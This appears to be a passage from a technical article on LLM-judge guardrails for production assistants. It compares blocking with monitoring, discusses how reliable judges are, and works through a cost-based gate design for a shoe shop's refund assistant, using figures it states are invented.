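Some vendors recommend using quality scores to monitor outputs rather than block them. Databricks' *Set up production monitoring* encourages teams to use the same scorers in development and production, but only to monitor traffic. Comet's *Guardrails overview* lists personal data and restricted topics as typical reasons to block, and hallucination and answer relevance as typical subjects for background evaluation. Comet's software doesn't enforce this division, since the company also sells an LLM judge that can block outputs.

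Shadow mode is useful only if the team labels the results. Uber runs each new version of its guardrail alongside the current one, but Pal and colleagues warn that the rate at which the two versions disagree isn't an error rate, because either could be wrong. A stronger model judges the interaction without seeing the guardrail's decision. People then decide the cases where that model and the guardrail disagree, and check a sample of the cases where they agree.

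A gate can send human reviewers only as many answers as they have time to check. In one of Bhavsar's examples, a company sends 8% of requests to reviewers. In another, reviewers can handle 500 of 100,000 requests a day, or 0.5%. If the first company also received 100,000 requests a day, it would need 16 times as many reviewers as the second.

Bhavsar's suggested thresholds would keep blocks rare. A gate using them blocks an answer only if its grounding score is below 0.10, and flags it for review if the score is below 0.50. But the shoe answer that falsely promised store credit scored 0.50 under Ragas's definition and 0.75 under DeepEval's, so this gate would deliver it without review. The block threshold catches only answers that are almost entirely invented, so it doesn't protect customers from an answer with a single costly false claim.

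Using a judge only on borderline cases saves time but adds another system to maintain. Uber tested a lightweight similarity search that passed uncertain cases to an LLM. The combination classified messages well, but the team preferred the LLM alone because it was simpler to run. A classifier trained on particular assistants did worse on assistants it hadn't been trained on. The smallest general model took a median of 81 milliseconds but approved only 49% to 67% of legitimate requests.

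Teams can also apply a score before the model writes a reply. For example, TruLens can use a relevance score to remove unrelated passages from the search results. A scoring mistake can still remove the passage with the right answer, but the user gets a reply, which the team can check with another scorer.

### Excluding a model instead of an answer

The routing gate in Dussert's framework, GovLLM, excludes whole models. A model m may receive traffic for a particular use only if

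s_i(m) ≥ θ_i for every criterion i

where s_i(m) is the model's score on criterion i, and θ_i (theta) is the minimum that the operator has set. Each extra criterion adds another chance of a mistake. If each of five criteria had an independent 10% chance of wrongly failing a sound model, the rule would exclude that model 41% of the time.

Some features make this kind of gate easier to justify than one that blocks single answers. GovLLM scores responses after users have received them, so nobody waits for the judge. Its scores combine many responses, which reduces random errors. If a model is removed, users can still get an answer from another one. A person must approve each model before it enters production, although a falling score can remove it automatically.

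In GovLLM, no model judges its own answers. Dussert cites research in which LLM judges favoured job applications written by models from their own family, but found no such preference among the four small models in the GovLLM tests. In hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, Husain and Shankar say that using the same model to answer and to judge is usually fine if its verdicts match human labels. Using a separate judge is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't show that the judge's verdicts are right.

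Dussert's labels are too few to show that either. Dussert created the 49 test cases without outside experts, nine or ten for each of five criteria. If a judge gets seven of ten cases right, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%. Dussert acknowledges this and puts the uncertainty at about 30 percentage points in either direction. Each case has four yes-or-no questions, but they concern the same answer, so they provide less evidence than four separate cases would.

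Other results suggest caution. When Dussert changed the order of the questions, one judge's agreement on privacy fell by 25 points. Assigning each criterion to the judge that did best on it raised overall agreement from 69.1% to 72.6%, but Dussert chose the judges and measured the gain on the same cases, so some of the gain is probably luck. Dussert hasn't tested the framework's automatic removal of declining models on production data. The 49 cases can help identify a very poor judge, such as the one that matched only 51.5% of the labels, but they can't show that another is reliable enough to justify taking a model out of service.

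### A decision for a refund assistant

Suppose the shoe shop wants its assistant to answer questions about refunds. All the figures in this example are invented.

The shop first defines the harm as a customer relying on a refund that the assistant promised but the policy doesn't allow. Each bad answer costs an average of €30 in refunds and disputes. A false block costs €4 because the customer contacts support, and a human review costs €2.

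Ordinary code can prevent much of this harm. The assistant must put the refund amount, deadline and payment method in separate fields, and the code compares them with the order record. An LLM judge then checks the rest of the answer for promises that the policy doesn't allow, such as an offer to waive the deadline. The software runs this yes-or-no check three times in parallel. Three votes against the answer count as a clear violation, one or two as uncertain, and none as a pass.

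The shop develops the judge's prompt on old answers, freezes it and runs the gate in shadow mode for a month. Of 10,000 refund answers, the exact checks would have stopped 200, and staff find that 190 of these were bad. The judge flags 300 of the remaining 9,800. Staff label all 300 and a random sample of 1,900 that it passed, without seeing the votes. The table shows what each action would cost per month:

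| Judge's result | Answers | Bad answers | Cost if delivered | Cost if blocked | Cost if reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear violation | 60 | 45 | €1,350 | €60 | €120 |
| Uncertain | 240 | 50 | €1,500 | €760 | €480 |
| Pass | 9,500 | About 35 | €1,050 | €37,860 | €19,000 |

The shop should therefore block clear violations, send uncertain answers to a person and deliver the rest. At these costs, blocking is cheaper than review only if more than half the answers in a group are bad. The true share of bad answers among clear violations is probably between 62% and 85%, and blocking is cheaper throughout that range. The number of bad answers that pass is less certain. Staff found seven in their sample, which is consistent with anything from 14 to 72 among all 9,500.

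If the reviewers make no mistakes, this design blocks 25 good answers a month, about 0.3% of them, and delivers about 35 bad answers instead of 320. The monthly cost falls from €9,600 to €1,630. The exact checks alone would reduce it to €3,940, so they account for most of the saving. The judge saves another €2,310 a month, and using it is justified only if that saving also outweighs the 40 hours needed to label 2,400 answers at a minute each.

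False blocks should be rare, and confirming that they are takes many labelled examples of good outputs. For an ordinary LLM judge, Husain and Shankar recommend 100 to 200 labelled examples for each kind of failure, with 30 to 50 good ones in the final test. But if a judge passes all 50 good examples, its false-block rate could still be almost 6%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 good examples with no false blocks.

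Human review works here because refunds can wait. Eight answers a day are uncertain, and the assistant tells these customers that a colleague will email them within two hours. The shop first turns the gate on for a tenth of its customers. Following Uber's practice, it uses the same frozen version throughout and keeps the previous one ready to restore.

When the gate blocks an answer, the customer sees this message instead: "I couldn't confirm an answer to your refund question. Here is our policy. You can also ask a colleague to decide, and your return deadline won't pass while you wait." The message mustn't sound like a refusal, or customers might give up on refunds they are owed.

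If the customer asks for a person, the software sends the support team the question, the retrieved passages and the withheld answer. A support employee decides whether to grant the refund and records whether the block was right. The shop still labels a random sample of blocks, because many customers won't ask for a person.

The employee may also want to know why the judge flagged an answer. A scorer in TruLens can't return reasons when it acts as a guardrail. OpenAI found that turning off written reasons cut the median delay by an average of 40% without reducing detection. The shop can therefore have the judge generate reasons afterwards, and only for blocked answers.

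If the judge doesn't return a score within five seconds, the answer goes to human review. During a long outage, staff would have to review more than 300 answers a day. To prevent this, the assistant stops answering refund questions after 20 unscored answers in an hour and instead shows the policy and the button for reaching a person.

### The gate record

Someone who takes over this gate in a year will need to know what it is for and why the shop chose its threshold. Mozilla.ai's *Benchmarks & Model Cards* applies a similar idea to benchmark results for guardrails. Its software treats two scores as comparable only if the dataset version, the meaning of the labels, the metric, the rule for setting thresholds and the testing software all match. A live gate needs the same details, along with its purpose and a person responsible for it. For the refund gate, the record could look like this, again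 with invented entries:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Stop promises of refunds that the policy doesn't allow |
| Metric definition | Votes, out of three, that the answer promises something the policy doesn't allow; more votes are worse |
| Library version | Gate code 1.8.2, with a lock file for all packages |
| Prompt hash | 7c1e90b4 |
| Judge snapshot | The provider's dated model name, all settings and the retirement date |
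| Threshold and evidence | Block at three votes (45 of 60 bad); review at one or two (50 of 240 bad); shadow test of November 2026 |
| Behaviour on failure | Human review after five seconds; policy text and contact button during an outage |
| Owner | Head of customer support |
| Next validation | 1 March 2027, or before any change to the prompt, judge, library or refund policy |

A prompt hash is a short code that software computes from the full text of the prompt. Changing even one character almost certainly changes the code, so the software can detect unreported edits.

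The entry for failures should cover more than outages. Since October, for example, DeepEval has had a separate error for prompts that are too long for the judge. Retrying won't fix that, so the gate can send the answer straight to a person.

The owner needs the authority to switch the gate off and shouldn't earn a bonus for a high pass rate. Each logged decision should include the version of the record that applied at the time, so staff can find every customer affected by a faulty prompt. If the validation date passes without new labels, the software should stop blocking on the judge's votes and send clear violations to human review. This adds 60 reviews a month, which the shop can handle until someone has tested the gate again.
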